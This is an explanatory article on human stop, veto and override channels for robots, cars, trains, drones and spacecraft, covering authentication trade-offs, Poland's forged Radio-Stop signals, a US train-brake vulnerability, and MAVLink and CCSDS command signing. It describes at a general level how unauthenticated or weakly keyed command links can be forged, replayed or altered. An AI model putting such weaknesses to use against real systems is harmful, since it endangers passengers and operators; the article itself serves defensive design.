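# Human veto and override channels for autonomous systems: authentication, shared control and compromise of the override itself

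## What is a human override channel, and how can it fail?

An override channel lets a person stop, pause or take over a machine that otherwise acts by itself. It includes everything between the person's decision and the machine's response: a button or screen, credentials that identify the sender, a wire or radio link, a component that checks whether the command is genuine, and the brake, relay or program that carries it out. The red button on a factory robot has a short channel, just a few metres of wire, and works for anyone who presses it. A channel from a control room to a drone may run through a login, a satellite and several computers, each with a different owner.

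Engineers add checks to an override channel to keep unauthorized people from giving orders through it, but each check can also block, delay or lose an order from an authorized user. Most disputes over how to build these channels stem from this conflict.

### Stopping, holding, taking over and authorising

A delivery robot, for example, might steer itself along the pavement with groceries while an operator in a control room watches a dozen such robots on screens. The operator can *stop* the robot, which ends a movement under way. A *hold* keeps it from moving until somebody sends a release (an order to start, resume or hand over control). In a *takeover*, the operator steers. The company may also require *authorisation* for some actions, so that the robot waits at every kerb until the operator lets it cross.

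A veto is an order that prevents or halts an action the machine would otherwise take, so stops and holds are both vetoes. An authorisation is a permission the machine must have before it acts. Override is the broad term for any order that replaces the machine's decision with a person's.

In cars, a single control can combine these. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers systems that help steer, brake and accelerate while the driver stays responsible. If the driver brakes harder than the system does, the driver's braking must override the system, which may not resume until the driver takes a separate action. The brake pedal therefore both overrides and holds. Pressing the accelerator harder also overrides the system, but it resumes afterwards without a further order.

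Takeovers also vary in form, and Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, distinguishes sharing control from trading it. In sharing, both act at once, as on some aircraft where a pilot can add force to the autopilot's while the autopilot keeps flying. In trading, either the human or the computer has the function, and someone has to settle when it passes from one to the other and who decides.

Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, work out when trading is worth the trouble. In their model a robot acts alone and a person may seize control, but unless the robot has offered to hand over, the attempt succeeds only with probability $p$. In simplified form, let $V_A$ be the expected future cost with the robot in control, $V_H$ the cost with the person in control, and $h$ the burden on the person of stepping in. Doing nothing costs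 $V_A$. Attempting a takeover costs on average $h + pV_H + (1-p)V_A$, which is lower only when

$$V_A - V_H > \frac{h}{p}.$$

Take $h = 2$. At $p = 0.8$, a takeover is worthwhile once the robot is doing worse than the person by 2.5; at $p = 0.2$, the gap has to reach 10. Banik and Hovakimyan intend $p$ as a rough summary of operator behaviour, including the influence of trust and workload, and they leave calibration on real operators to future work. But the calculation is the same whatever causes an attempt to fail. A bad radio link lowers $p$ just as a tired operator does, so the gap must be larger before intervention is worthwhile.

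### Waiting for consent, or acting unless vetoed

The usual vocabulary for dividing decisions between people and computers comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles that sets out a ten-level scale of automation. In Sheridan's simplified 1992 version, which Inagaki reproduces, the computer offers no help at level 1 and decides everything at level 10, ignoring the human. The middle levels, 5 and 6, look similar. At level 5 the computer suggests an action and "executes that suggestion if the human approves", while at level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution".

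Level 5 and level 6 robots differ in what they do when no message arrives from the operator. A level 5 robot stays at the kerb, while a level 6 robot crosses the road. A radio failure therefore leaves the level 5 robot stranded and the level 6 robot unsupervised. To make a level 5 robot cross, an attacker has to forge an authorisation, whereas with a level 6 robot the attacker only has to block the operator's veto.

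Level 5 can overload the operator with requests. If each of twelve robots reaches a kerb every two minutes, the operator gets a request every ten seconds, all day. At that pace, the operator approves mostly by reflex. A designer can, and probably should, mix levels in one machine. The robot might dodge pedestrians without asking, change its route unless the operator vetoes the change, and wait for consent only at busy roads.

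The UN regulation uses both patterns. In a "driver-confirmed" manoeuvre, such as a lane change that the car proposes, the car does not start until the driver confirms. In a "system-initiated" one, the car only has to give the driver enough notice to react, where possible at least three seconds. That is a short time to notice a message, judge it and act, although the driver can still override the manoeuvre after it begins. The 2024 text left the section for detailed requirements on system-initiated manoeuvres blank and marked it as reserved. When a UNECE working party discussed amendments in 2026, Norway's representative objected that extending such manoeuvres and hands-off driving could bring assisted driving too close to automated driving.

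The same choice arises with AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's agents by risk, traces its levels to Sheridan and Verplank. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates agents that may act only after human approval from those that act alone within set bounds. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) calls the user of a fairly independent agent an "approver" and the user of a fully independent one an "observer", who can step in only by using an emergency off switch.

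Unlike level 6, the observer role gives a person no fixed time to object before the agent acts, so any veto comes afterwards. That may be acceptable for a robot halfway along a pavement, but it is too late to stop a payment or the deletion of a database.

In practice, people seem to shift from approving an agent's actions in advance to vetoing them as they gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises a February 2026 study in which Anthropic examined millions of interactions with its models, including its coding agent. Experienced users more often let the agent proceed without approving each step, but they also interrupted it more often. This shift makes the quality of the channel they use to interrupt the agent more important.

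### One stop order, from the operator to the wheels

Suppose an operator sees on camera that robot 14 is heading for an open trench, and presses Stop. The *interface* turns the press into an order that names the robot and the action. The operator's terminal attaches a *credential*, which is evidence of who is sending the order. The *link*, here a mobile network, carries the order to the robot. The *verifier* on the robot checks whether the order is genuine and whether the sender is allowed to give it. If so, the *actuator* cuts the motor and applies the brake. The operator knows the stop worked only when the robot reports that its wheel sensors read zero.

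Any of these steps can fail while the rest are in perfect order.

| Step | One way it fails | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | The operator has robot 41 selected, not 14 | The wrong robot stops |
| Credential | A former employee's login still works | A stranger can give orders |
| Link | The robot is in an underpass without coverage | The order arrives late or never |
| Verifier | The robot's list of operators is out of date | The robot refuses a newly hired operator |
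| Actuator | The brake is worn | The robot accepts the order and rolls on |
| Confirmation | The screen shows "stopped" on receipt of the order | The operator looks away from a moving robot |

Small failure rates add up along such a chain. If each of the five steps from interface to actuator works 99 times in 100, and they fail independently, about 95 stop orders in 100 get through. Delay also matters, because a robot moving at 1.5 metres a second, a brisk walking pace, travels three metres, perhaps into the trench, while an order spends two seconds in the network. The UN regulation sets direct limits on some of these steps. The controls must not cause confusion about which system is active, and overriding the steering may take no more than 50 newtons, about the weight of five kilograms.

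Even a stop that works perfectly helps only if stopping is safe. Engineers use the term *safe state* for a condition in which the machine can remain without causing harm. The delivery robot is in a safe state when braked on a wide pavement, but not on a tram line. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) note in *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities for AI safety, that shutting a system down may require handing a critical task, such as driving, to a specialised system that limits the risk. Under the UN regulation, a car whose driver has stopped responding must come to a safe stop. On a highway, a car with a driver-confirmed or system-initiated lane-change feature must also be able to move towards a slower or emergency lane first, where that is possible and safe.

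### Keys, signatures and nonces

Credentials for remote orders usually rest on cryptography. A *secret key* is a long random number that its holder keeps hidden. In the simplest arrangement, the terminal and the robot store the same secret key, and the robot accepts an order only if it comes with a value that only someone holding that key could have computed. A thief who extracts the key from one robot can give that robot orders, and can command the whole fleet if every robot shares the key.

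A key pair avoids this. The terminal keeps the secret key, and the robot stores a matching *public key*, which doesn't need to be hidden because nobody can feasibly derive the secret key from it. The terminal uses the order and the secret key to compute a *digital signature*, a value that anyone with the public key can check. If somebody changes "stop" to "release" on the way, the signature no longer matches. The robot must still hold the right public key, since anyone who can replace it with their own can give orders as the operator. A valid signature also shows only that somebody used the secret key, not who they were or whether they understood what they were signing.

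Signatures alone do not prevent replay. Someone could record a genuine signed release on Tuesday and resend it on Wednesday, and the signature would still be valid. Each order therefore includes a *nonce*, a number used once, and the robot rejects any order whose number it has already accepted. If the robot generates the number, the terminal has to fetch it before sending an order, so a stop needs a link that works in both directions.

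### Missed stops, forged stops and forged releases

A *missed stop* is a genuine stop order that fails to take effect in time. A *forged stop* is a stop order that the machine obeys even though the sender wasn't entitled to give it. A *forged release* is a false order to start, resume or hand over control, which the machine obeys. With the delivery robot, a missed stop can cause a collision, a forged stop usually delays the groceries, and a forged release can put a stranger in charge of a moving vehicle.

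To illustrate the tradeoff with invented numbers, suppose the company adds a check that wrongly refuses 1% of genuine orders and catches 90% of forged ones. In a year, operators send 1,000 genuine stops and pranksters attempt ten forged ones. The check would block about ten genuine stops and prevent about nine forged ones. That does more harm than good if a missed stop can injure someone and a forged one mostly wastes time. If the check is applied to releases instead, with the same numbers, it delays about ten restarts and prevents strangers from setting a robot moving about nine times, which looks well worth it. Whether to add the check therefore depends on which order it applies to and how often people try to forge that order.

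To reduce missed stops, the company might give the stop credential to couriers and shopkeepers along the route. But if that credential also signs releases, every copy is another chance for someone to forge a release. Song and colleagues call for emergency responses that do not introduce new vulnerabilities, and sharing the credential this way would introduce one. With separate keys for stopping and releasing, more people could stop the system without making forged releases more likely. The company could then even let any passer-by press an emergency stop, or require a quorum of several people to approve a release.

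A forged stop can still cause harm, and on the tram line it is as dangerous as a missed one. If a prankster halts the robot every afternoon, the operators also learn to release it quickly without checking why it stopped, which makes it easier to trick them into releasing a robot that should stay stopped.

UNECE applies a similar asymmetry to cars without using cryptography. The driver can switch the assistance off at any time, but switching it on takes a deliberate action, and it becomes active only when the driver is in the seat and belted. The system is also off each time the driver starts the engine, whatever the previous setting.

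## Should anyone be able to stop the machine?

In a factory, anyone should be able to stop the machine. *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015), the international standard for emergency stops, requires that a single human action trigger the stop. Entering a password would add a second action, and the person who sees someone's sleeve caught in a roller may be a cleaner or a visitor who has no password.

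The stop must work at all times and take priority over all the machine's other functions, without interfering with other protection such as fire suppression. Once someone has pressed the stop button, the machine stays stopped and start commands have no effect until a person deliberately resets it by releasing the button. Releasing the button must not start the machine by itself, so restarting takes at least one more action.

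A less obvious requirement is that people should be able to decide whether to press the button without considering the consequences. The designer therefore has to work out beforehand how hard to brake, in what order to shut things down, and what must keep running. A magnetic chuck, for example, holds a piece of metal in place while the machine works on it, and cutting its power mid-turn could send the piece flying. A factory can let strangers press the button because an engineer has already made pressing it safe. The standard does not cover machines "where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk".

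A wired button also has some protection against misuse without cryptography. A prankster has to walk up to it, where other people can see, and can stop only the machinery it controls. Over radio, a prankster can be kilometres away and stop every machine in range at once. That makes the case much weaker for an open radio stop, one that works without *authentication* (a check on who sent the order), although Poland's railways have used one for decades.

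### Forged stops on Polish railways

In August 1980, near Otłoczyn, a freight train set off without permission onto a line where a passenger train was coming the other way. The signallers knew the trains were heading for each other but had no way to stop either. Sixty-seven people died. After the crash, the railways decided to introduce Radio-Stop, a radio signal that makes trains brake, according to *Radio-Stop nie wiadomo skąd* (2023), an article in the rail magazine *Z Biegiem Szyn*.

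The Radio-Stop signal stops trains regardless of who sent it. In its safety report for 2018, Poland's rail regulator said the signal was easy to misuse because it was relatively simple. But a simple signal suited the accident that Radio-Stop was meant to prevent, because a signaller with seconds to act needs to reach every train nearby, whichever company runs it. The radios of the time also probably offered no practical way to verify a sender.

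In late August 2023, a series of forged stops made the system's weakness international news. The table draws on *Unauthorized interference in railway operations causing train stoppages increases in Poland* from the Ukrainian transport site CFTS, *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms* from TVN24, and *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions* from Reuters.

| Date | Where | What happened |
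|---|---|---|
| 25 August, about 23:30 | Around Szczecin, in the north-west | More than 20 trains stopped; traffic resumed at about 02:00 |
| 27 August | Warsaw–Białystok route, in the north-east | Trains stopped again, twice between Sokółka and Szepietowo |
| 29 August, by 13:00 | Łódź, Mazovia, Opole and Pomerania regions | 25 passenger trains stopped |

During the Szczecin incident, the Russian national anthem played over the railway radios. A senior security official told the Polish Press Agency that he had no doubt Russia was behind the stops. The deputy coordinator of the special services said that Russia had an interest in destabilising Poland, but that no information yet linked it to the incidents. On 27 August, the authorities arrested two men in Białystok. One was a serving police officer, whom the force dismissed after he was charged. More forged stops followed after investigators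 had seized the two men's radios.

The network operator's spokesperson told TVN24 that passengers had been in no danger, and the company stressed in the Reuters story that Radio-Stop was not part of rail traffic control. Someone who forges the signal can make a train brake but can't set it moving, switch the points or turn a red light green. Radio-Stop is close to a *stop-only channel*, which can bring a machine to a safe state and do nothing else. If the same unprotected signal could also release trains, the pranksters of 2023 could have caused a collision like the one at Otłoczyn.

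### What the auditors found

Forged stops were a routine nuisance long before August 2023. In its audit of railway crisis management, *Funkcjonowanie systemów zarządzania kryzysowego na kolei* (2024), Poland's Supreme Audit Office (NIK) counted signals from unauthorised or unknown senders and the delays they caused. The last column of the table gives the ratio of the two.

| Period | Unauthorised signals | Total delay (minutes) | Minutes per signal |
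|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 488 | 495 | 1.0 |
| 2021 | 440 | 1,785 | 4.1 |
| 2022 | 482 | 560 | 1.2 |
| 2023, to 30 September | 561 | 1,494 | 2.7 |

Over the whole period, the average delay was a little over two minutes. One faulty software update to the signalling equipment in March 2022 caused 128,579 minutes of delay, about 30 times as much as all these forged stops together.

The delay figures look too low, though. If 20 trains around Szczecin had all stood still from 23:30 to 02:00, that night alone would have produced 3,000 minutes of delay, twice NIK's total for the first nine months of 2023. Either most of the trains started moving much sooner, or the count is incomplete. The number of incidents is also uncertain. For 2021, NIK reports 440 and the rail regulator 557, while the accident investigation commission reports 706 uses of Radio-Stop, including 460 signals whose sender it could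 not identify.

Delay is also a poor measure of harm when someone stops a train for a further purpose, such as theft. According to the regulator's 2018 report, gangs sometimes used the signal to halt freight trains and steal gravel or fuel from them.

But Radio-Stop has also prevented accidents, 58 of them between the start of 2012 and the middle of 2017, according to an earlier NIK audit quoted in *Radio-Stop nie wiadomo skąd*. Over the same period, the operator recorded 1,873 unauthorised signals, or about 32 for every accident prevented. NIK complained that the operator did little more than log the cases and look for the culprits, and that the railway guards rarely found them.

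The operator has since tried other measures. In November 2020 it told its regional offices to have the radios in signal boxes checked for identification numbers, and to check nearby locomotives whenever an alarm arrived without one. In August 2023 it met the train companies to discuss misuse, and that December it added alarms from outside equipment to its hazard register. An identification number helps investigators find a careless employee, but it does not prevent a forged stop, because the train has already braked by the time anybody looks at the number.

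A lasting fix would mean replacing the radio. Poland is moving to GSM-R, a digital railway network based on mobile-phone technology, which only registered devices can join. In August 2024 the rail network operator, PKP PLK (2024), told an industry association that it was making every effort to introduce GSM-R, and it has since started using the system on several lines, including one out of Warsaw.

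Poland's rollout of GSM-R radio progressed unevenly in 2026. Workers began putting up the last mast on the Central Railway Line, one of the country's main routes, in the spring, according to Railway Pro's *Poland completes installation of GSM-R on the Central Railway Line*. The operator had finished its tests there by October, as netTG.pl's *PLK zakończyły testy łączności GSM-R na CMK* reports. But Telecompaper's *Polish railway carrier PKP PLK gets 9 bids for contract* shows that in July the operator was still choosing a contractor for a 735 million złoty job to extend the network and complete works already under way. Some routes will probably keep the old radio for years and remain vulnerable to forged stop signals.

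A forged Radio-Stop halts the trains within range of one transmitter, but a fault in the shared equipment of GSM-R, the digital radio system, can halt trains across a whole country. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Tajemnicza awaria w Niemczech. Przestały jeździć pociągi* (2026), a failure of the digital radio system stopped trains all over Germany for about two hours on the evening of 23 June 2026.

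### The American brake link

Many American freight trains use a radio link that can be forged. A device on the last car sends data to another in the locomotive and can apply the brakes from the rear on command. In July 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned of a weakness in this link, catalogued as CVE-2025-1727. The protocol does not properly authenticate brake commands, so an outsider can send them, according to CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025). The attack does not work over the internet, so the attacker has to be near the train. CISA knew of no case in which anyone had carried it out.

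Radio-Stop is open because any railway worker in the area might be the first to notice a danger. The American link connects one locomotive with the rear of one train, and only that train's crew has a legitimate reason to use it, so leaving out authentication doesn't give anyone else a useful way to stop the train in an emergency. Authentication might still block a genuine command, but the driver also has the ordinary brake at the front.

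The possible harm is also greater. CISA warns that forged commands could cause a sudden stop or "induce brake failure". In the second case, an attacker's brake command could leave the crew unable to stop the train later, so the Polish operator's argument that its system can only brake would offer little reassurance.

SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio* reports that the industry had known about the problem for 20 years. One obstacle is that several manufacturers share the vulnerable protocol, so none of them can fix it alone. Siemens, one of the manufacturers, says no software fix is planned. The Association of American Railroads, whose standards committee maintains the protocol, is working on new equipment and protocols to replace it.

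### When is an open stop cheaper?

To choose between an open stop and an authenticated one, an operator can compare the yearly cost of forged stops with that of blocked genuine ones. Let $F$ be the number of forged stops a year and $C$ the average cost of each. Let $E$ be the number of emergencies a year, $q$ the chance that authentication blocks a genuine stop, and $H$ the harm that follows when it does. The open stop is the better choice when

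$$F \times C < E \times q \times H.$$

Suppose a machine has one emergency every ten years, so $E = 0.1$. Authentication blocks 2% of genuine stops, and each blocked stop causes $50 million of harm. The right-hand side is then $0.1 \times 0.02 \times 50$ million, or $100,000 a year. If pranksters forge five stops a year and each costs $30,000, the forgeries cost $150,000 a year, and authentication is worth having. If each costs $5,000, they cost $25,000 a year, and the stop should need no authentication.

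The hardest number to estimate is probably $q$. It includes expired keys and mistyped passwords, but also every emergency in which the only person who notices the danger has no credential. For a machine working among the public, that could happen far more than 2% of the time. In the $30,000 example, the open stop becomes the better choice again if $q$ is above 3%. Good engineering can also lower $q$. At 0.4%, the right-hand side falls to $20,000, and authentication pays off even when a forged stop costs only $5,000.

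NIK's figures for 2012 to 2017 allow a rough version of this calculation for Radio-Stop. If authentication had blocked 2% of the genuine stops that prevented those 58 accidents, about 1.2 of the accidents would have happened. At an invented $10 million per accident, the harm would have been $11.6 million, or about $6,200 for each of the 1,873 forged stops. The open stop was therefore the better choice if the average forgery cost less than $6,200. That may well have been the case if most forgeries caused delays of only a few minutes, although a forged stop that let a gang empty a fuel wagon would raise the average.

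The formula overstates the value of authentication in some ways. It leaves out the price of new radios for every locomotive and signal box, and it assumes that authentication catches every forgery. It also leaves out stops that come from inside the machine, which no check on radio messages would catch. Zubrzycka-Wasil, in *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland*, describes a separate case in which 30 Polish trains would not run after a rival of their manufacturer had serviced them. Hackers hired by the maintenance company found software that appeared to immobilise the trains under certain conditions, such as spending more than ten days at a competitor's workshop. The manufacturer was suspected of putting it there to win back maintenance work.

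The formula also undervalues authentication because it relies on averages. Pranksters and thieves stop a few trains at a time, and the railway recovers within minutes. A hostile state could save its forged stops for a night when the army needed the tracks. Years of minor forgeries are poor evidence of how much damage that attack would do, so an operator that takes the threat seriously might want authentication even where the formula favours an open stop.

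### Easy to stop, hard to restart

A common compromise, like the separate keys for the delivery robot, is to accept a stop command from almost anyone but require a signed order to release the machine. A forger can then halt the machine but can't set it moving.

Strict restart rules, however, make every forged stop last longer. Suppose a forged stop costs $5,000 when the operator can restart the machine after ten minutes. If a new procedure requires a supervisor's approval and an on-site inspection, the halt may last an hour and cost $30,000, which is enough to make the open stop the worse choice in the earlier example. An operator who wants both an open stop and a strict restart therefore needs people who can authorise a restart quickly at any hour.

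A designer might instead let an unauthenticated stop expire after, say, a minute, unless someone with a credential extends it. A prank would stop the machine for only a minute. But if somebody is still trapped and the person who pressed the button has no credential, the machine will restart with the trapped person inside. The factory standard rules out expiring stops by requiring the stop to hold until a person resets it.

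The compromise fails when stopping is dangerous. A drone that cuts its motors falls on whoever is below, and a driverless taxi that halts in a busy lane can cause a crash or block an ambulance. A train that brakes in a burning tunnel leaves its passengers in the smoke, and a strict restart procedure keeps them there.

Even a small risk of this kind can make an open stop cost more than it is worth. In the earlier low-cost case, there were five forged stops a year at $5,000 each. If one forged stop in a thousand causes a $50 million accident, the expected cost of each rises by $50,000. The yearly cost then rises from $25,000 to $275,000, well above the $100,000 that an open stop is worth. The break-even rate is about three such accidents per ten thousand forged stops, and few operators could show that their own rate is lower.

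One remedy is to change what the stop does. ISO allows an emergency stop to trigger other actions where these reduce the risk, such as reversing a movement. A drone could land, or a taxi could pull over. But the machine would then have to find clear ground or a free stretch of kerb, and it may be relying on the same cameras and software whose mistake prompted someone to press the button. Simply cutting the power avoids that dependence but may cause the accident the stop was meant to prevent.

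The rules for stopping such machines should probably differ for nearby and distant people. Someone standing next to a stationary taxi can see whether it is safe to keep it there, and can hold up only that taxi, so a button on the outside could reasonably work for anyone while the car is standing still. A radio order that could halt a hundred moving taxis at once should require a credential.

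## How can a machine tell that an order comes from an authorised person?

Before a machine obeys a remote order that needs a credential, it has five things to establish:

1. Is the message intact, or did it change on the way?
2. Is it fresh, or a copy of an old one?
3. Which device sent it?
4. Which person was using the device?
5. Is that person entitled to give this order now?

Cryptography is good at detecting altered messages, replayed messages and false devices, but it gives only indirect evidence of who is using a device. If a thief picks up an operator's unlocked tablet, orders sent from it will pass all three checks. Whether a person may give an order depends on rosters, contracts and laws, which can change while the machine is operating.

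### A signed stop order, field by field

Suppose robot 14 is again heading for an open trench and the operator presses Stop. The terminal sends an order with six fields.

| Field | Example | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Robot 14 | A copy of the order also stops robot 15 |
| Command | Stop | Someone can attach the signature to a release |
| Sender | Terminal 3 | The robot can't tell which key to check, and the log doesn't show where the order came from |
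| Counter | 5021 | A recording of the order works again and again |
| Expiry | 14:32:10 | Someone can hold the order back and deliver it an hour later |
| Signature | A value computed from all the other fields | Anyone can write an order |

These failures are most dangerous when the order is a release. Suppose the operator releases robot 14 at 9:00 after a repair, but interference blocks the order. The operator blames the network and sends the mechanic back to look. At 9:10, someone who recorded the order transmits it to the robot. The robot has never accepted an order with that counter value, so unless the order has an expiry time, the robot starts moving while the mechanic's hand is in the wheel.

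The field naming the target machine matters more when the robots use public keys. Every robot in the fleet can then check terminal 3's signature, so only the machine number in the order, 14, stops robot 15 from carrying it out. Guidance from the Aerospace Corporation, an American non-profit that advises on space systems, recommends making commands unique enough that one spacecraft cannot process another's, and notes that separate keys for each spacecraft may already achieve this.

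The robot's verifier then checks the order:

1. The message arrived without transmission errors.
2. It names robot 14.
3. The robot holds a key for terminal 3, and the signature matches.
4. The counter is higher than the last one the robot accepted from that terminal.
5. The order has not expired.
6. Terminal 3 may send stop orders at this hour.

If all of this holds, the robot brakes, stores the new counter and reports its wheel speed. If it stored the counter before checking the signature, a forged order with an enormous counter would fail the check but still make the robot reject every later genuine order as old. MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)*, a specification for messages to and from small drones, prevents this by forbidding receivers to update their record of the time from a wrongly signed message.

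Each check can also cause the robot to miss a genuine stop order. If the robot's clock runs a minute fast, it will treat an order valid for ten seconds as already expired when it arrives. A designer can avoid this by putting expiry times on release orders but not on stop orders.

The control room might issue each operator a permission that expires at the end of the shift, so that a dismissed employee loses access without anyone updating the robots. But if the server that issues permissions fails at the change of shift, nobody can stop the robots. It would be safer to let permission to stop the robots last a week and permission to release them last one shift.

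### Signing orders to a drone

ArduPilot and PX4, the two main open-source autopilots for drones, both use the MAVLink protocol. Its first version has no authentication (*Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT*, 2026), so a drone using it accepts commands from anyone who can transmit to it. Version 2 added optional signing.

The drone and the ground station store the same 32-byte secret key. To sign a message, the sender puts the key, the message and the time through a hash function, which turns any input into a short value that nobody can feasibly reverse. The sender attaches the first 48 bits of the result to the message. The receiver repeats the calculation and checks that those bits match.

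MAVLink calls this value a signature, but cryptographers would call it a *message authentication code* because both sides hold the same key, so anyone who can check the value can also produce it.

The timestamp in each message serves as both a counter and an expiry time. It has to rise with every message from the same sender on the same link, and the drone rejects any message timestamped more than a minute behind its own clock. A minute is a long window, because a drone flying at 15 metres a second covers 900 metres in that time. An order that an attacker delays for 50 seconds can still take effect far from where the operator intended. A newer message from the ground station would invalidate the delayed one, unless the attacker is blocking newer messages too.

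The scheme also depends on the drone saving the time before it loses power. PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* explains that the autopilot does this during an orderly shutdown, but that most people switch a drone off by pulling out the battery. The drone then usually restarts with the time saved when someone last installed a key, so older recordings may pass as new. MAVLink recommends saving the time at least once a minute and correcting it once the drone has a satellite-navigation fix.

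MAVLink lets each developer decide which unsigned messages a drone should accept. Even with signing on, PX4 always accepts unsigned radio status reports, positions of nearby aircraft, and collision warnings. The equipment that sends these messages may not support signing, and a drone that ignored a genuine collision warning could hit something. But if the drone swerves automatically when it receives a warning, a forged warning can change its course much as a forged order would.

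If a drone goes missing and its key has become corrupted, the specification allows the ground station to display the position reported in its wrongly signed messages, with a conspicuous warning that the information is unsafe. This exception seems sensible because a person can decide whether to search at a doubtful position, whereas a drone that obeyed doubtful orders would act without any human check.

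Signing doesn't encrypt messages, so an eavesdropper can still read them, and it doesn't prevent jamming. PX4 stores the signing key on a memory card, so anyone with physical access to the drone can turn signing off by removing the card.

Encryption by the mobile network does not replace signing. *When Connectivity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an experiment in which a drone was controlled remotely over 5G through a compromised base station. The encryption protected only the radio hop. The base station decrypted each command, as it normally would, and could then alter it before passing it on. The drone carried out the altered command while the ground station showed an apparently normal session. A signature that only the drone and the operator's terminal can compute would have exposed the change.

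### Signing orders to a spacecraft

Spacecraft operators use a comparable design, described in the *Space Data Link Security Protocol* (2024). This standard comes from the Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), through which the American, European, Russian, Chinese and other space agencies agree on common standards. Only the spacecraft and the mission control centre hold the keys, so the ground station between them can relay commands but cannot forge them.

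| | MAVLink 2 signing | CCSDS baseline for commands |
|---|---|---|
| Key | 256 bits, shared | 256 bits, shared |
| Authentication code | 48 bits | 128 bits |
| Protection against replay | Time, which must rise | 32-bit counter, which must rise |
| Limit on delay | About one minute | None from the counter itself |
| Encryption | None | Optional, not in the baseline |

The large difference in code length comes from whether failed attempts are limited. A spacecraft could refuse all commands after a number of failed attempts, much as a cash machine keeps a card after a few wrong PINs. The US standards institute NIST suggests such a limit, which makes a 64-bit code sufficient. CCSDS rejected the idea because an attacker could fail on purpose and lock the operators out of their own spacecraft. The spacecraft therefore allows any number of attempts and needs a code long enough to make guessing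 hopeless.

If an attacker can make $N$ guesses, and $R$ is the highest acceptable chance that one of them succeeds, the code needs at least

$$\log_2 \frac{N}{R}$$

bits. CCSDS assumes that the attacker sends 64 commands a second for 48 hours, the longest it expects a key to stay in use. That makes $N$ = 11,059,200. For $R$ it takes the chance that a command garbled in transmission slips through the ordinary error checks, on the reasoning that a forged command should be no likelier to get in than an accidental one. Depending on the quality of the link, the answer is between 78 and 118 bits, which CCSDS rounded up to 128.

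On the same assumptions, an attacker would have about a one in 25 million chance of guessing a 48-bit MAVLink code, or about one in 2.4 billion if the drone flies for half an hour. A faster link allows more guesses, but a poorly chosen key may well be a weaker point than the short code. MAVLink lets an operator make the key from a typed phrase, and someone who has recorded a few signed messages can test likely phrases on their own computer without sending the drone anything.

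Replay protection can block genuine commands. Suppose mission control sends commands 101, 102 and 103, and 102 arrives damaged. The spacecraft accepts 101 and waits for 102 and 103 to be sent again. Meanwhile, a controller sends an urgent command, 104, by a route that skips the queue, and the spacecraft accepts it. When 102 and 103 arrive again, their numbers are lower than 104, so the spacecraft rejects them as replays and reports a security failure. CCSDS generally advises against mixing queued and urgent commands on one channel while queued ones are still waiting. An emergency stop is the sort of order that people send past the queue, so a stop channel should have its own counter.

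Counters also get out of step in emergencies. CCSDS describes a spacecraft that is tumbling or has lost its transmitter, so controllers have to send commands without hearing back and can't tell which counter value it expects. To allow for lost messages, the spacecraft accepts any number within a set window above the last one, but the gap may have grown wider than that window. The remedy is a separate set of keys and counters, stored in memory that survives a power failure and used only for recovery.

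The protocol deliberately omits authentication codes from the commands that manage retransmission, because the spacecraft has to handle transmission errors before it checks for forgeries. An attacker could forge these commands to interrupt a session. CCSDS accepts this risk because the interruption is temporary and the legitimate operator can reset the process. That is probably the right choice for a science satellite, but a temporary interruption would prevent a machine that must stop within two seconds from stopping in time.

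CCSDS also does not cover protection against jamming, which needs different radio techniques, or proof of origin that would convince a third party. It assumes that the agencies trust each other. It warns against encrypting commands without authenticating them, because an attacker may be able to alter an encrypted command without being able to read it.

### How many operators use signing?

Many drone operators leave message signing off. PX4 disables it by default, and *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) describes it as often disabled. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) also finds limited uptake, citing weak hardware, lost performance and the difficulty of managing keys in systems designed for minimal overhead.

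MAVLink does not require cryptographic authentication unless someone enables signing. In March 2026 the CVE Program officially recorded this default as a vulnerability in *PX4 Autopilot Missing authentication for critical function* (2026). According to CISA's *ICSA-26-090-02* (2026), a person with access to the link could run any command on the autopilot's computer. The advisory lists transport, emergency services and the defence industry among the affected sectors.

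Practice among satellite operators is more divided. The European Space Agency authenticates commands to its Copernicus Sentinel satellites with shared keys and a counter, according to *Toward Space-Based Public Key Systems* (2026). *scsp URI and SCSP* (2026), a working draft on the website of the IETF, the internet standards body, says that established defence and agency missions protect their commands, but many older, commercial and small satellites use no authentication.

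Firmer figures exist only for small samples. *Space Odyssey*, a 2023 study of satellite software, surveyed 19 professional developers. Respondents reported that three of 17 satellites had no measures to keep outsiders from taking control, according to Gizmodo's *Satellites are lagging years behind on cybersecurity* (2023). In *SatBleed*, Planta, Rederlechner and colleagues (2026) found weaknesses in radio modules for small satellites, including missing replay protection and short authentication codes. They inferred from public recordings of satellite signals that 28 of 64 active missions were plausibly open to takeover, but did not test any satellite in orbit.

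Some of the resistance comes from project managers. In a message to the CCSDS working group on link security, Weiss (2025) recalled many past missions that "would not entertain any manner of security", and thought that a lightweight algorithm would make managers less reluctant. They have some reason to be reluctant, since a satellite that rejects its owner's commands is lost for good and most satellites have never been attacked.

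### Who is at the keyboard?

People were imitating authorised voices long before AI. *Cyber Safety and Security for Pilot Assistance*, a set of slides by Kevin Driscoll of Honeywell on remote assistance for pilots, collects cases of "phantom controllers", people who pose as air traffic controllers over the radio. Driscoll gives 18 cases in Britain in 1999 and several a year in the United States, and considers them underreported. Some of the American controllers who went on strike in 1981 became phantom controllers. They would have been hard to detect because they knew the vocabulary and had been authorised controllers until the strike.

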